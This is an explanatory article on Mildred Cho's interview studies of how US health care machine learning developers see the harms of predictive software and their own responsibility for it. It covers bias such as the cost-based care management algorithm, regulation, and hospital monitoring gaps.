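# Mildred Cho's interview studies of how health care AI developers see their ethical responsibilities

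## Why Cho's team interviewed developers, and how

Mildred Cho is a bioethicist at Stanford University who studies how medical researchers and technology companies handle ethical questions. In 2019 and 2020, she and her colleagues interviewed 40 people who build machine learning software for health care in the United States and asked them about the harms their products could do. "Developer" here means anyone who helps build such software, from data scientist to executive. Three papers analyse those interviews. *Machine learning for precision medicine* (den Braven, Nichol and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which the team watched 20 other developers plan a diabetes tool.

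The interviews concern predictive analytics, which is machine learning software that uses patient data to forecast events such as a readmission, a sudden decline or a high bill. The software learns patterns from the records of past patients, then looks for them in new records. For example, InSight, made by a small company called Dascena, warns of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. It reads the vital signs in a patient's electronic health record and alerts physicians in real time. *A Typology of Existing Machine Learning–Based Predictive Analytic Tools* (Nichol, Batten and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dascena advertised that InSight could forecast a patient's condition four hours ahead.

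Regulators find such products hard to oversee because even the person who wrote an algorithm may be unable to tell how it reached a result, and the algorithm can change as new data come in. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) points out that US oversight has been moving towards self-regulation, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing to assess how a company develops its software instead of reviewing each product. Self-regulation works only if the people who build the software see preventing harm as part of their job, so Cho's team set out to learn whether they do.

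Before the interviews, Cho suspected that programmers who work on health care software might not know all the risks of their own products. They rarely get formal ethics training, according to Stanford Medicine's *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI*, and Cho told the magazine that many have no medical background.

### The grants and the survey of products

Most of this work grew out of a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The grant, *Integrating Ethics into Machine Learning for Precision Medicine*, ran from June 2019 to March 2022 with Cho as principal investigator, and paid $605,875 in the 2020 fiscal year. Precision medicine uses genetic, clinical and other data to fit care to the individual patient. The project's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, starts from the premise that designers must know that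 a design expresses values before they can ask whether those values are the right ones.

The project had three aims. The first was to catalogue US projects that applied machine learning to precision medicine and ask people with a stake in them what they valued. The second was to study, through interviews and site visits, how developers make design decisions and whether they see values among their reasons. The third was to test whether group exercises made developers more aware of the values involved. These exercises would be based on "design rationale", a method in which designers spell out the reasons for each choice.

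A second grant, *Identifying Potential Barriers to and Enablers of Development of Ethical Machine Learning*, came from the Greenwall Foundation, which funds work in bioethics. This grant had the narrower purpose of finding out what hinders safe and ethical machine learning in medicine, now that the tools are being built by companies that are new to health care and may not recognise its ethical problems.

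To choose whom to interview, the team first needed to know who made these products. For their 2021 survey, Nichol and colleagues searched business news, research literature and job advertisements. The news search ran from April 2015 to February 2019. They counted a product if it was marketed as making health care predictions, using data from electronic health records and aiming to improve care while cutting costs, and if at least one identifiable US health system or provider had put it into use. They found 106 products from 96 companies in 1,288 articles and other sources.

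Of the 106 products, 62 predicted the onset or course of disease, 48 made predictions about treatment, 38 forecast costs or use of services, 34 warned of deterioration or adverse events such as sepsis, and 33 predicted admissions or readmissions. Two thirds did more than one of these things. Only 15 of the 96 companies had a chief executive with a clinical degree, though 62 had a clinician among their top executives or on the board. The survey relied on marketing material and company websites, which are good evidence of what companies were selling but not of how well the products worked.

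### Whom the team interviewed

The team picked 15 of the 96 organisations, using quotas so that the mix of sizes and types would resemble the larger group. (The abstract of the 2023 paper gives the total as 106, which is the number of products in the survey; the body gives 96.) Within each organisation, the researchers searched LinkedIn for job titles such as data scientist, software engineer or manager, and messaged people in the order the search listed them, to limit their own influence on the choice. They also used snowball sampling, in which people already contacted refer others. They contacted 76 people, and 40 agreed to take part.

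The table compares the companies in Nichol and colleagues' survey with the organisations and people in their interview study.

| | Companies in the survey (96) | Organisations chosen (15) | People interviewed (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 employees | 34 (35%) | 6 (40%) | 19 (48%) |
| 51–1,000 employees | 25 (26%) | 3 (20%) | 5 (12%) |
| More than 1,000 employees | 37 (39%) | 6 (40%) | 16 (40%) |
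| Health care software or IT | 68 (71%) | 10 (67%) | 29 (72%) |
| General software or IT | 14 (15%) | 2 (13%) | 3 (8%) |
| Health insurer | 6 (6%) | 2 (13%) | 3 (8%) |
| Hospital or health system | 8 (8%) | 1 (7%) | 5 (12%) |

The quotas worked fairly well for organisations, but the interviewees were less evenly spread. Nearly half worked at firms with 50 employees or fewer, and all five hospital developers came from a single hospital or health system, so anything those five had in common may reflect that one employer.

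Sixteen of the 40 developers interviewed had extensive managerial duties, nine had some and 15 had none. Twenty-five combined hands-on data work with other functions, such as leadership, while the rest worked only with data. Fourteen, about a third of the group, held an advanced degree in a health-related field (four had medical degrees, five had doctorates and five had master's degrees), so they do not fit the picture of developers as newcomers to medicine. Of the other 26, nine had doctorates in other subjects, six had master's degrees and 11 had bachelor's degrees.

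Cho and Pamela Sankar, a researcher in medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, conceived and designed the study. Ariadne Nichol of Stanford is first author of all three interview papers. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) reports that either Nichol or Meghan Halley, also at Stanford, conducted each interview. The contribution notes in Nichol and co-authors' 2023 paper also credit Cho with collecting data. Participant numbers in the quotations run up to 42 because the numbering includes two people, P04 and P27, whom the team left out for incomplete data, according to the 2023 paper's appendix.

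### The interviews and the coding

The researchers conducted semi-structured interviews by video call, in which the interviewer followed a prepared guide but could pursue whatever came up. They had refined the guide in pilot interviews with developers who were not in the final sample. The team planned an hour for each interview, and the recordings average 49 minutes. Each participant received a $100 gift card.

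The papers differ on whether the interviewers raised the subject of responsibility. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol and colleagues write that developers revealed their views on it "even though we did not ask about them directly". According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the team asked developers about "their role in mitigation". Both papers list the topics in the interview guide: the person's background and training, the goals of the company and product, what helped or hindered development, and the product's possible benefits and harms. *Not in my AI* adds regulation and oversight. Neither list includes responsibility, which supports the account in *Not in my AI*. But a semi-structured interview leaves room for follow-up questions, and Stanford Medicine reports that Cho asked developers what to do about the downsides they had named. The interviewers probably asked some developers a question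 close to "whose job is this?" and did not ask others, so a developer who never mentioned responsibility may not have been asked about it.

The team coded the transcripts, which means they labelled passages by theme to compare them across people. All the team members read a subset of the transcripts and drew up a list of concepts, then revised it over several rounds of trial coding. At least two members then coded each interview independently and settled their differences by discussion. Neither paper reports how often the coders differed, so readers have to judge the categories by the quotations the team printed.

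The three papers analyze the same transcripts to answer different questions. *Not in my AI*, in the proceedings of the 2023 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, examines how developers talked about responsibility. A second paper, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2023, covers the harms developers saw, what they thought caused them and what they thought anyone could do about them. *Moral Engagement and Disengagement in Health Care AI Development*, published in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics* in April 2024, returns to responsibility at greater length. Agreement among the papers is not replication, because all three draw on interviews with the same 40 people.

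### Moral engagement and disengagement

The analysis of responsibility draws on two ideas from psychology. The first is moral disengagement, a term from Albert Bandura. Most people avoid doing what they think is wrong because they would feel guilty. Bandura argued that certain kinds of reasoning remove this restraint, so that a person can do harm without feeling guilty. For instance, they might tell themselves that the harm is small or that someone else is to blame.

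Cho's team borrowed Bandura's term "moral disengagement" for statements that distanced a developer's work from its harms by playing down either the risk or the developer's part in dealing with it. Nichol and colleagues report only that these statements resemble rationales other researchers have recorded elsewhere. They do not claim that Bandura's mechanism was at work in the people they interviewed, and they make no claims about psychological processes in general. That restraint is right, because a remark such as "the doctor makes the final decision" might be an excuse or an accurate description of how a hospital uses the product, and the transcript alone is often not enough to tell which.

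The team used the label "moral engagement" for the opposite kind of statement. A statement counted if the speaker showed awareness of a moral issue, recognised that conflicting interests could create a dilemma, accepted responsibility, or tied that responsibility to personal values. This definition is so broad that a developer who merely notices that a design choice raises a moral question gets the same label as one who accepts blame for a wrong prediction. A count of "engaged" developers is therefore a poor measure of how many accept the task that self-regulation would give them.

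The second idea, the Rest model, helps to distinguish these. Named after the psychologist James Rest, it divides ethical decision-making into moral awareness, judgment, intention and action. Suppose an engineer is choosing how high a risk score must be before a sepsis tool sends an alert. Awareness is seeing that the choice affects which patients the tool will miss. Judgment is working out which setting would be right. Intention is deciding to use that setting even if it makes the product harder to sell, and action is using it. A person can stop at any point. Nichol and colleagues use the model to argue that knowing about harms is not enough, since a developer who can list every risk may still not see the decisions behind them as moral ones, or as theirs to make.

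### Limits of the interviews

Interviews are good for finding out what kinds of reasons people give, but much weaker for finding out how common each reason is. Nichol and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure frequency or to generalise broadly. They looked for traits of people or companies associated with a better understanding of harms and found none, though they say the sample may have been too small to reveal any. The sample also came mainly from the private sector, so developers in universities or government may think differently.

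Nearly half of the people contacted did not take part, and those who did knew they were talking to researchers. People in that position tend to give answers that make them look good, which den Braven and colleagues later cited as a reason not to rely solely on direct questions about ethics. If this tendency affected the 40 interviews, it probably made developers sound more concerned about harm than they are at work. Statements that dismiss responsibility would then be more revealing, since the speaker had little to gain by making them.

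The researchers also did not watch anyone at work. When a developer described steering colleagues away from a harmful design, the team had only that person's account, and it could not see what other developers did if they didn't mention the subject. In terms of the Rest model, the interviews provide evidence about awareness, some evidence about judgment and intention, and only reports of action.

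The interviews are also old. Recruitment ended in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the products discussed were built to predict events from patient records. The developers may have changed their minds since then, and people who now build medical chatbots or software that drafts clinical notes may never have shared their views.

### The project on datasets

Cho's next NIH project, *Fairness in Practice*, moves from developers' sense of responsibility to the data they use. It began in September 2024 and was due to run until the end of June 2027, with $499,530 for the first fiscal year. The team planned to interview about 100 investigators from 50 NIH-funded projects on AI for health care, and ask what they mean by diversity and representation in a dataset and what they do to achieve them. Scientists often use these words differently. For example, diversity may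 mean a range of genetic markers to one scientist and a range of patient-reported races and ethnic groups to another. The team would then develop practical guidance through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel of experts usually answers several rounds of questions to try to reach agreement.

A later listing appears to describe the same project under another title, *Evidence-based guidance to support internal and external validity of AI healthcare datasets*. Find Trial's *Making health AI datasets fairer and more reliable*, a third-party summary last reviewed in May 2026, lists the project as active. It matches the earlier record in its university, its 50 NIH-funded projects and its "microethics" approach, which examines how everyday technical decisions put broad ethical goals into practice. But it doesn't name an investigator and has a different NIH application number. It also refers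 to generalisability and systematic error, where the 2024 abstract referred to diversity and representation, and doesn't explain the change. According to the summary, the team "may" interview researchers. Neither record lists any publications or links the grant to *Fairness and Bias in Biomedical AI/ML*, which Cho co-wrote with Martinez-Martin, Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues on a closely related subject.

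## The harms developers saw, and how some played them down

In their 2023 paper, Nichol and colleagues sorted the harms that developers described into harms to individual patients, to groups of patients and to the health system as a whole.

Developers worried about harm to individuals from what the team called "misdirection of health care", in which software steers care away from people who need it or towards people who don't. Two developers said a badly designed model could rate a sick patient as low risk, and the patient might then go without treatment. Developers also worried about privacy, because companies might share sensitive health information that a developer did not need for the task.

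For groups, developers worried mainly about bias, meaning systematic errors that lead to differences in treatment with no medical reason. Software can pick up bias from the doctors whose records it learns from. Stanford Medicine describes a program that scientists at Duke University Hospital designed to identify children at risk of sepsis. The program took longer to flag Latino children than white children because doctors had taken longer to diagnose sepsis in Latino children.

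Among harms to the health system, developers mentioned alarm fatigue, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. They also thought physicians might lose skills, and one said that unmonitored software could contradict established medical and public health practice. Others worried that many of these tools may turn out to be useless, wasting time and money that could have gone to other ways of improving care.

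Cho told Stanford Medicine that most developers could name quite a few harms and that they were "thinking on a much bigger level" than she had expected. The 2023 paper supports a slightly weaker claim, because Nichol and colleagues list the harms named by the whole group and don't report how many each person named. The developers were also answering a direct question about harms, and they may think about harms less at work. Some of their awareness probably came from the news. Participant 6 explained bias by citing a high-profile study published in October 2019, while Cho's team was still recruiting.

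### How predicting cost disadvantages Black patients

That study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examines commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals want them to go to the patients with the greatest need. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next, and hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, while doctors decided about those between the 55th and 97th.

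Obermeyer and colleagues studied data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses because they received less care. The researchers suggest several reasons for this, including trouble getting to appointments, competing demands from work, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

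Suppose a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill. The software predicts lower costs for the Black patient and assigns that patient a lower risk score, so the White patient is more likely to reach the threshold. Black patients have to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

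The software did not use race as an input, and it passed one common test of fairness. The test asks whether Black and White patients with the same risk score R have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

If Y is cost, the two sides are roughly equal, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. They are far apart if Y is the number of chronic illnesses. The software predicted cost, so a developer who checked only cost would have found little wrong.

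Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients lost out. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

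Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the ones with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that developers who care about need predict something closer to it than cost, such as the number of chronic diseases. Developers who want to forecast cost can build a correction for unfairness into the goal the model optimises.

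At least two of the developers Cho's team interviewed saw the problem with predicting or optimising for cost. Participant 17 worried that optimising for cost could produce biased algorithms. Participant 5 said that developers often predict cost because it is easy to understand, and that this can lead to irrelevant or harmful predictions. Nichol and colleagues report in *Not in my AI* that Participant 5's group advised another team on what to predict and "did steer them away from cost-based outcomes".

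### What developers blamed, and what they did about it

Developers saw some causes of harm, such as opacity, as part of machine learning itself. Participant 18 said that "the scariest thing" was a model that predicts well when nobody knows why, and Participant 35 pointed out that racial bias could go undetected in such a model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a hospital gave pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressive treatment, so they survived more often than other pneumonia patients. Models trained on those records then predicted that patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying. A doctor who can see that a model has learned this will know not to trust it, but in an opaque model the mistake could go unnoticed.

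Another cause was poor generalisation, where a model works on the patients it learned from but fails on others. Chen and colleagues cite software for reading chest X-rays that did well on new images from the same hospital but much worse on images from a different one. Developers also criticised the belief that more data is always better, which they associated with newcomers to health care. Participant 3 said a large dataset can simply be a chance to make bigger mistakes.

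Health records also cause problems. Clinicians enter information in several formats, prescriptions and laboratory results are often in separate systems, and no standard governs what a record must contain. Participant 42 said that a developer may not realise they have "overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage". An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training data instead of patterns that hold for new patients. Developers can also misread records because treatment is complicated. The more data they collect about a person, the easier it becomes to identify that person from supposedly anonymous records.

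Developers also blamed the technology industry's attitude to failure. Technology companies often treat mistakes as a normal and acceptable part of innovation, which Participant 3 called "antithetical to medicine". Participant 2 found health care work scary because a mistake could kill someone, whereas elsewhere it might only mean that an Uber didn't turn up. Developers thought hype made this worse by making products seem more advanced than they were, or their adoption by hospitals seem inevitable.

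Most of the remedies they described were things a team could do itself. Participant 16's team gave up some performance to make its work "very transparent", so outsiders could check it. Others worked with clinicians throughout development to make sure the predictions were useful and to see how clinicians used the tool. Participant 25 valued colleagues who were humble enough to think through unintended consequences and ask, "how would I feel if I were someone predicted in this model".

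Transparency is a sensible remedy for opacity, and clinicians can explain a strange record or an unusual course of treatment. Hype is harder for a development team to counter, because executives and sales staff have reasons to encourage it. Shared values might help if the people who decide when a product is ready to sell also hold them. But Nichol and colleagues did not design the interviews to match remedies with particular causes, and they had no data on whether any remedy reduced harm.

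### Four arguments that played down the risk

In *Not in my AI*, Nichol and colleagues label eight kinds of statement as moral disengagement. Four play down the risk, and the rest pass responsibility to someone else. The printed quotations are short and the interviewers may not have pressed for evidence, so the speakers may have had better reasons than those in the paper.

Participant 20 argued that the harms are no different in health care. On privacy, this developer said that with stolen financial data "somebody can way more ruin your life" than by revealing a diagnosis. Supporting that claim would require comparing what happens to people after each kind of leak, including lost jobs, stigma and how much of the damage they can undo. An employer who learns of a diagnosis can't be made to forget it, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card. Participant 20 offered only an opinion and weakened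 it by making an exception for "a couple of conditions". The comparison also leaves out wrong predictions, which can deprive a patient of treatment. Even if the two kinds of leak were equally bad, that would be a reason to protect both kinds of data.

Participant 16 thought that the status quo is worse. People find it scary when a computer makes a projection, this developer said, but it is scarier that a person can "make a decision based on their gut". This is the best of the four arguments because it may well be true of some products, and researchers can test it by comparing similar patients whose clinicians did and did not use the software, both overall and within each patient group. Chen and colleagues note that models might even reduce existing bias in care. The Duke sepsis program shows why nobody should assume this, though, since software trained on doctors' decisions can repeat their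 mistakes. Participant 16 offered only an intuition about human judgment, not a comparison. But this developer's team also gave up performance for transparency, so a remark that the researchers count as disengagement can come from someone who takes precautions.

Participant 15 acknowledged "all sorts of really terrible uses of machine learning" that mostly penalise people who are already disadvantaged, but still wanted to see "machine learning helping medicine". Benefits can justify risks, as they often do with drugs and surgery. A good case for a particular product would measure both and show who gets the benefits, who bears the harms and whether the harms are avoidable. Participant 15 spoke of what the whole field might offer, which can't justify any one product. The care management software helped the patients it selected, but much of the harm to Black patients was avoidable, because the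 hospital could have used a model that predicted illness.

Participant 10 thought that bias was more of a problem for other technologies, such as devices, and said of clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians, "I really don't see a huge amount of risk." Participant 10 relied on personal experience, which is weak evidence here because this kind of bias is easy to miss. The makers of the care management software, for example, could have looked at its inputs and cost predictions without noticing anything wrong. The right evidence would be an audit of the developer's own products in use, with results for each group of patients. The care management software and the Duke program were both meant to guide decisions about patients' care, so the field that Participant 10 considered low-risk already had examples of bias.

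### What academic developers said

Two other studies asked university researchers about similar issues. *Academic machine learning researchers' ethical perspectives on algorithm development for health care* (2023), by Kasun, Ryan and colleagues, reported on semi-structured interviews with 10 researchers. All 10 thought their work had ethical significance. Their concerns included biased samples, unreliable labels, the choice of what a model should predict and whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

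That unanimity is less impressive given how the researchers were recruited and interviewed. *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes 10 researchers who are probably the same people, since the two papers share most of their authors and both draw on a larger study. The team approached 33 researchers, found partly through recommendations from experts, including experts in AI ethics, and only these 10 took part. The interviewers asked directly about ethical issues, and people who agree to such an interview are unlikely to say that their work raises none. One of the 10 did make the same complaint as Cho's developers, saying that the "move fast, break things" mantra "doesn't really work in healthcare".

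For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants, five were faculty members and one was a programmer. Their main concern was training data that underrepresents people of colour. They also talked about privacy, harm to patients, models that fail on new data, and technology companies that push products into hospitals for profit.

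Awareness varied more in these groups. One participant stayed silent until the facilitator asked a direct question, then admitted they had little training: "I don't even know what the problems are." Another said, "I'm not really focused on ethics. I tend to focus more on accuracy."

In all the studies, people who build medical AI could name serious harms, and biased data was among the main ones. The teams interviewed different people, but their answers could still be similar partly because they had read about the same problem, since bias in medical algorithms had received a lot of attention by then.

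Differences in the samples may explain some of the rest. Most of Cho's developers worked for companies with products on the market, which could be why they thought of alarm fatigue and wasted money, while Kasun's researchers talked about data and testing. But Kim and colleagues planned separate papers on different stages of development, so Kasun and colleagues may have left out what the researchers said about clinical use. The participants who knew least about ethics were in the study with the most students and assistants, whereas many of Cho's developers were senior managers. The group setting could have reminded people of harms they would not have thought of alone, or made them reluctant to admit ignorance in front of colleagues.

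Fantus and colleagues suggest teaching developers to recognise when a technical problem is also an ethical one. The participant who preferred accuracy to ethics shows why this would help. The care management software predicted cost accurately, but this put Black patients at a disadvantage because they received less care, which made their costs lower. Developers have to choose what a model should predict before they can make it more accurate, and in that case the choice determined who got help.

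## Whom developers held responsible, and what the team concludes for oversight

When Cho asked developers what to do about the harms they had named, they tended to "pass the buck" to their bosses, their companies, the health systems that used the software or the physicians, according to Stanford Medicine. The phrase she heard most often was "at the end of the day", as in "At the end of the day, this is a business". Developers also told her that they were just low-level data scientists, so it wasn't their problem. That description could not have fit everyone interviewed for the three papers, since 25 of the 40 had managerial duties.

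In *Not in my AI*, Nichol and colleagues describe four arguments that play down the developer's responsibility by passing the task of preventing harm to the clinician, the user, someone with different expertise, or the regulator. Bosses and companies are not on this list, although Cho mentioned them to the magazine. In the paper, they describe pressure from employers more sympathetically, as a moral conflict that developers face.

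### Clinicians, users and other experts

Participant 9 said that the software "totally leaves it in the clinician's hands" and compared it to a cartoon dog that turns into an arrow to show people where to look. Participant 40 also saw the clinician as a safeguard, and Participant 14 thought clinicians were responsible for understanding the details of any algorithm they used. Clinicians have information about a patient that the software lacks, and they can ignore its advice.

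But a tool that directs clinicians' attention to one place also draws it away from others. If a sepsis tool fails to flag a patient, the clinician gets no alert to overrule. Even when doctors review the results, they may not fix the problem. Doctors had the final say on many of the patients scored by the care management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but they corrected little of its bias. Participant 14 also expected a lot of clinicians, since the developers themselves may not know why a model predicts well.

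Participant 31 said that harm depends on users' motives, while producers of analytics "intend them to be used for general good". The team called this argument "off-label use", after the medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators haven't approved. Participant 31 has a point, because a company can't watch all its customers, and a hospital may use a risk score for something nobody tested. But good intentions don't prevent misuse, and a product can also do harm when it is used as its makers intended, as it did when hospitals used predicted cost to choose patients for extra help.

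Developers can at least tell users where a model works badly. Peter Washington, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii who took part in Cho's later design exercise, told Stanford Medicine that "a few quick lines of code" can calculate fairness metrics, which show how a model performs for different groups of patients. He said very few teams do this as standard practice. Developers need demographic data for the calculation, and they have to check the right outcome; cost was the wrong one for the care management software.

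Participant 17 said, "I'm not like a health economist type of person", and gave what they called "the unsatisfactory answer" that their work had not tried to optimise for "any of that". The paper doesn't print the question, so it is unclear what "that" was. Admitting the limits of one's expertise is better than guessing, and a data scientist shouldn't have to do a health economist's job. But somebody has to do it, so a developer who notices the gap should ask for help or tell a manager. Participant 17 had noticed at least one problem, that optimising for cost can introduce bias.

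### The appeal to regulation

Participant 26 and some colleagues raised a concern with their company. After discussing it, they were "sort of okay" with going ahead because "there's federal laws in place to prevent that from happening". The printed quotation identifies neither the concern nor the laws.

Unlike a developer's own conscience, regulation applies to competitors too, so a company doesn't lose business to them by taking precautions. The government can also punish violations. Participant 38 thought regulation could protect patients' privacy, and Participant 13 thought it could make the public trust the technology more. But Nichol and colleagues (2023) report that developers overall knew little about the laws that applied to their products. Participant 16 doubted that regulation would work well on software that keeps changing.

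The FDA will often not catch problems with predictive tools, because only a fairly small share of them count as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. One exemption covers administrative software for health care facilities, including programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care. Another covers some software that advises clinicians. This second exemption rests on an idea much like Participant 9's, but it sensibly requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

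The FDA tried a form of self-regulation for software that does count as a device. Its precertification pilot focused on a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", as den Braven and colleagues recount. It was meant to let a company with a good record get its products to market with less review. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to adopt such a system. In their 2023 paper, Nichol and colleagues still described the FDA's process-based approach as "nascent" and in need of more piloting.

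The FDA has since issued guidance on change control plans, in which a company describes planned software updates so that the agency can review them along with the original product. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on what companies should submit about AI-enabled devices throughout the product's life. Both documents apply to devices, so they don't cover the many predictive tools that fall outside the definition of a device. Den Braven and colleagues add that the US government has rolled back its mandates for "responsible AI". In July 2026, the description of *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026), a KFF podcast episode with the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello, said that the rules were "still being written".

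### The "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals

A model that works well when a hospital buys it can get worse over time, because the hospital's equipment, treatment guidelines and mix of patients change, and new records stop resembling the ones it was trained on. This is called data drift, and someone has to keep checking for it.

In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) examined who does that checking. They interviewed 21 experts, including 10 clinical informaticists (specialists in health data systems), five legal or ethics experts, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all of them talked about drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling decisions, but none described a well-established system for monitoring AI. An informaticist at a major academic medical centre said that about five years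 earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that they then started with a yearly check.

One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The system wasn't an AI tool, but the example shows how long a hospital can miss a serious fault in its software.

Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum", because many professions are involved in hospital AI and none has taken on monitoring it. A computer scientist told them that monitoring was "not my role", much as Participant 17 had told Cho's team. The computer scientist suggested the hospital's IT staff, then decided they were too busy with old software and that nobody currently involved was a natural fit. A legal expert said relying on the physician to catch errors was like sending a whole soccer team off the field except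 for the goalie.

Each argument made by the developers in Cho's studies can sound reasonable on its own. The main problem is that passing a task to someone else only works if that person knows it is theirs and has the time, knowledge and authority to do it.

Owens and colleagues think poor monitoring is partly due to "strategic ignorance", meaning that hospitals benefit from not knowing about failures because they may avoid liability for them. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that monitoring is poor. Interviewees said that institutions knew about the problems but feared being "left behind". They also described overworked IT departments and trained staff who left for better-paid jobs, which could cause the same neglect without any strategy. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so other hospitals may do better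 or worse.

One informaticist suggested modeling AI oversight on the rules for hospital laboratories. In the US, these laboratories must have a director who is responsible for their work, and they must validate tests locally even if the FDA has approved them. An equivalent director for AI would at least make clear who is responsible for monitoring, though hospitals would have to pay for the staff to do it.

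### Developers who accepted responsibility

Other developers in Cho's study saw preventing harm as partly their job. Participant 8 said that if a model wrongly flagged someone as having a condition and the treatment caused them distress, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Participant 26 probably wouldn't have stayed at their company without believing that its products would also benefit members of the health plans.

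Participant 24 gave the clearest account of how a technical choice becomes a moral one, using the example of an algorithm that decides whether an insurer should pay a claim. Such an algorithm can score each claim by how likely it is to be valid, and the insurer pays the claims that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the developer lowers the threshold. An insurer gets 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not.

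| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 800 | 880 |
| Valid claims denied | 100 | 20 |
| Invalid claims paid | 10 | 50 |
| Invalid claims denied | 90 | 50 |
| Precision (share of paid claims that are valid) | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Recall (share of valid claims that are paid) | 88.9% | 97.8% |

With the lower threshold, the insurer wrongly denies 80 fewer claims but pays 40 more invalid ones. The algorithm is the same in both columns. The developer can't work out mathematically which column is better, because that depends on how bad it is to deny a sick person's valid claim compared with paying an invalid one.

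Participant 24 said that data scientists have "tremendous powers" because the people they work for don't really understand precision and recall, so "it's up to you to use your own judgment". This developer would rather see claims paid than denied and would set the algorithm accordingly. In terms of the Rest model, Participant 24 showed awareness, judgment and intention.

Participant 24 was right to think about the patients, but it is worrying that the decision might depend on one person's conscience. A colleague who cared more about the insurer's costs could choose the high threshold, and managers who didn't understand the terms might never realise that anyone had made a choice. Developers in this position should show the people in charge a table like the one above, with estimates from real data, and ask them to make the decision openly.

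### Conflicts with employers and customers

Many of the statements the team counted as moral engagement were about conflicting interests, mostly financial ones. Participant 25 said the purpose of the work was to help people, but it was "a fine line to walk every day" because the company sold its products to other businesses. The business that buys such a product and the patients whose data the product uses may want different things.

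Participant 1 worried about what would happen when someone combined genomic data with data from other sources. This developer wanted safeguards to ensure that the data "doesn't ever go near underwriters", the people who assess risk for an insurer, and that companies used it only to improve patients' health. The worry is reasonable because the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse coverage, doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

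Participant 20 seemed resigned to misuse. This developer said that neither they nor their company advocated it, but that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do". That could be an excuse or an accurate description of how little power an employee has over what customers do. Training might help a developer who is making excuses, but one who can't prevent the misuse needs measures such as contracts that forbid it or a manager who will turn down the sale.

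Nichol and colleagues report that few of the developers who showed moral awareness described doing anything to prevent harm, possibly because they didn't know how or felt they lacked the power. Participant 5, whose group steered another team away from predicting cost, was an exception. That group had been brought in to advise on what the model should predict, so it was in a good position to object.

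### How many developers accepted responsibility

In its 2024 paper, the team reports that 28 of the 40 participants (70%) made at least one statement that showed moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only awareness of a moral issue. Some went further, for example by recognising responsibility or describing opportunities to act, but the abstract doesn't say how many. The share of developers who accepted the task that self-regulation would give them was therefore probably well below 70%. The 70% figure is itself uncertain, because the sample wasn't random and even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

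*Not in my AI* gives a more positive account of the same interviews. In it, Nichol and colleagues write that almost all the statements showing awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, "or at least recognized the role of developers in potentially causing harm". The quoted qualification may explain the difference, since a person can recognise that developers might cause harm without agreeing to do anything about it.

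The conference paper also claims that there was "almost no overlap" between the developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones. The printed quotations make this hard to believe. The paper uses Participant 26 as an example of both engagement, for wanting the products to benefit members, and disengagement, for relying on federal law. Participant 20 is another example of disengagement, but this participant's resigned remark about companies appears in the section on engagement. Participant 15 acknowledged harm to disadvantaged people, and Participant 17 saw the danger of optimising for cost. Under the team's broad definition, which requires only awareness of a moral issue, all four could count as engaged.

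These four are half of the eight developers the paper quotes as examples of disengagement. The team may have applied the definition more strictly than its wording requires, or the quotations may be unusual. But the 2024 paper's abstract doesn't repeat the claim, and says only that developers "varied widely" and that there were examples of both.

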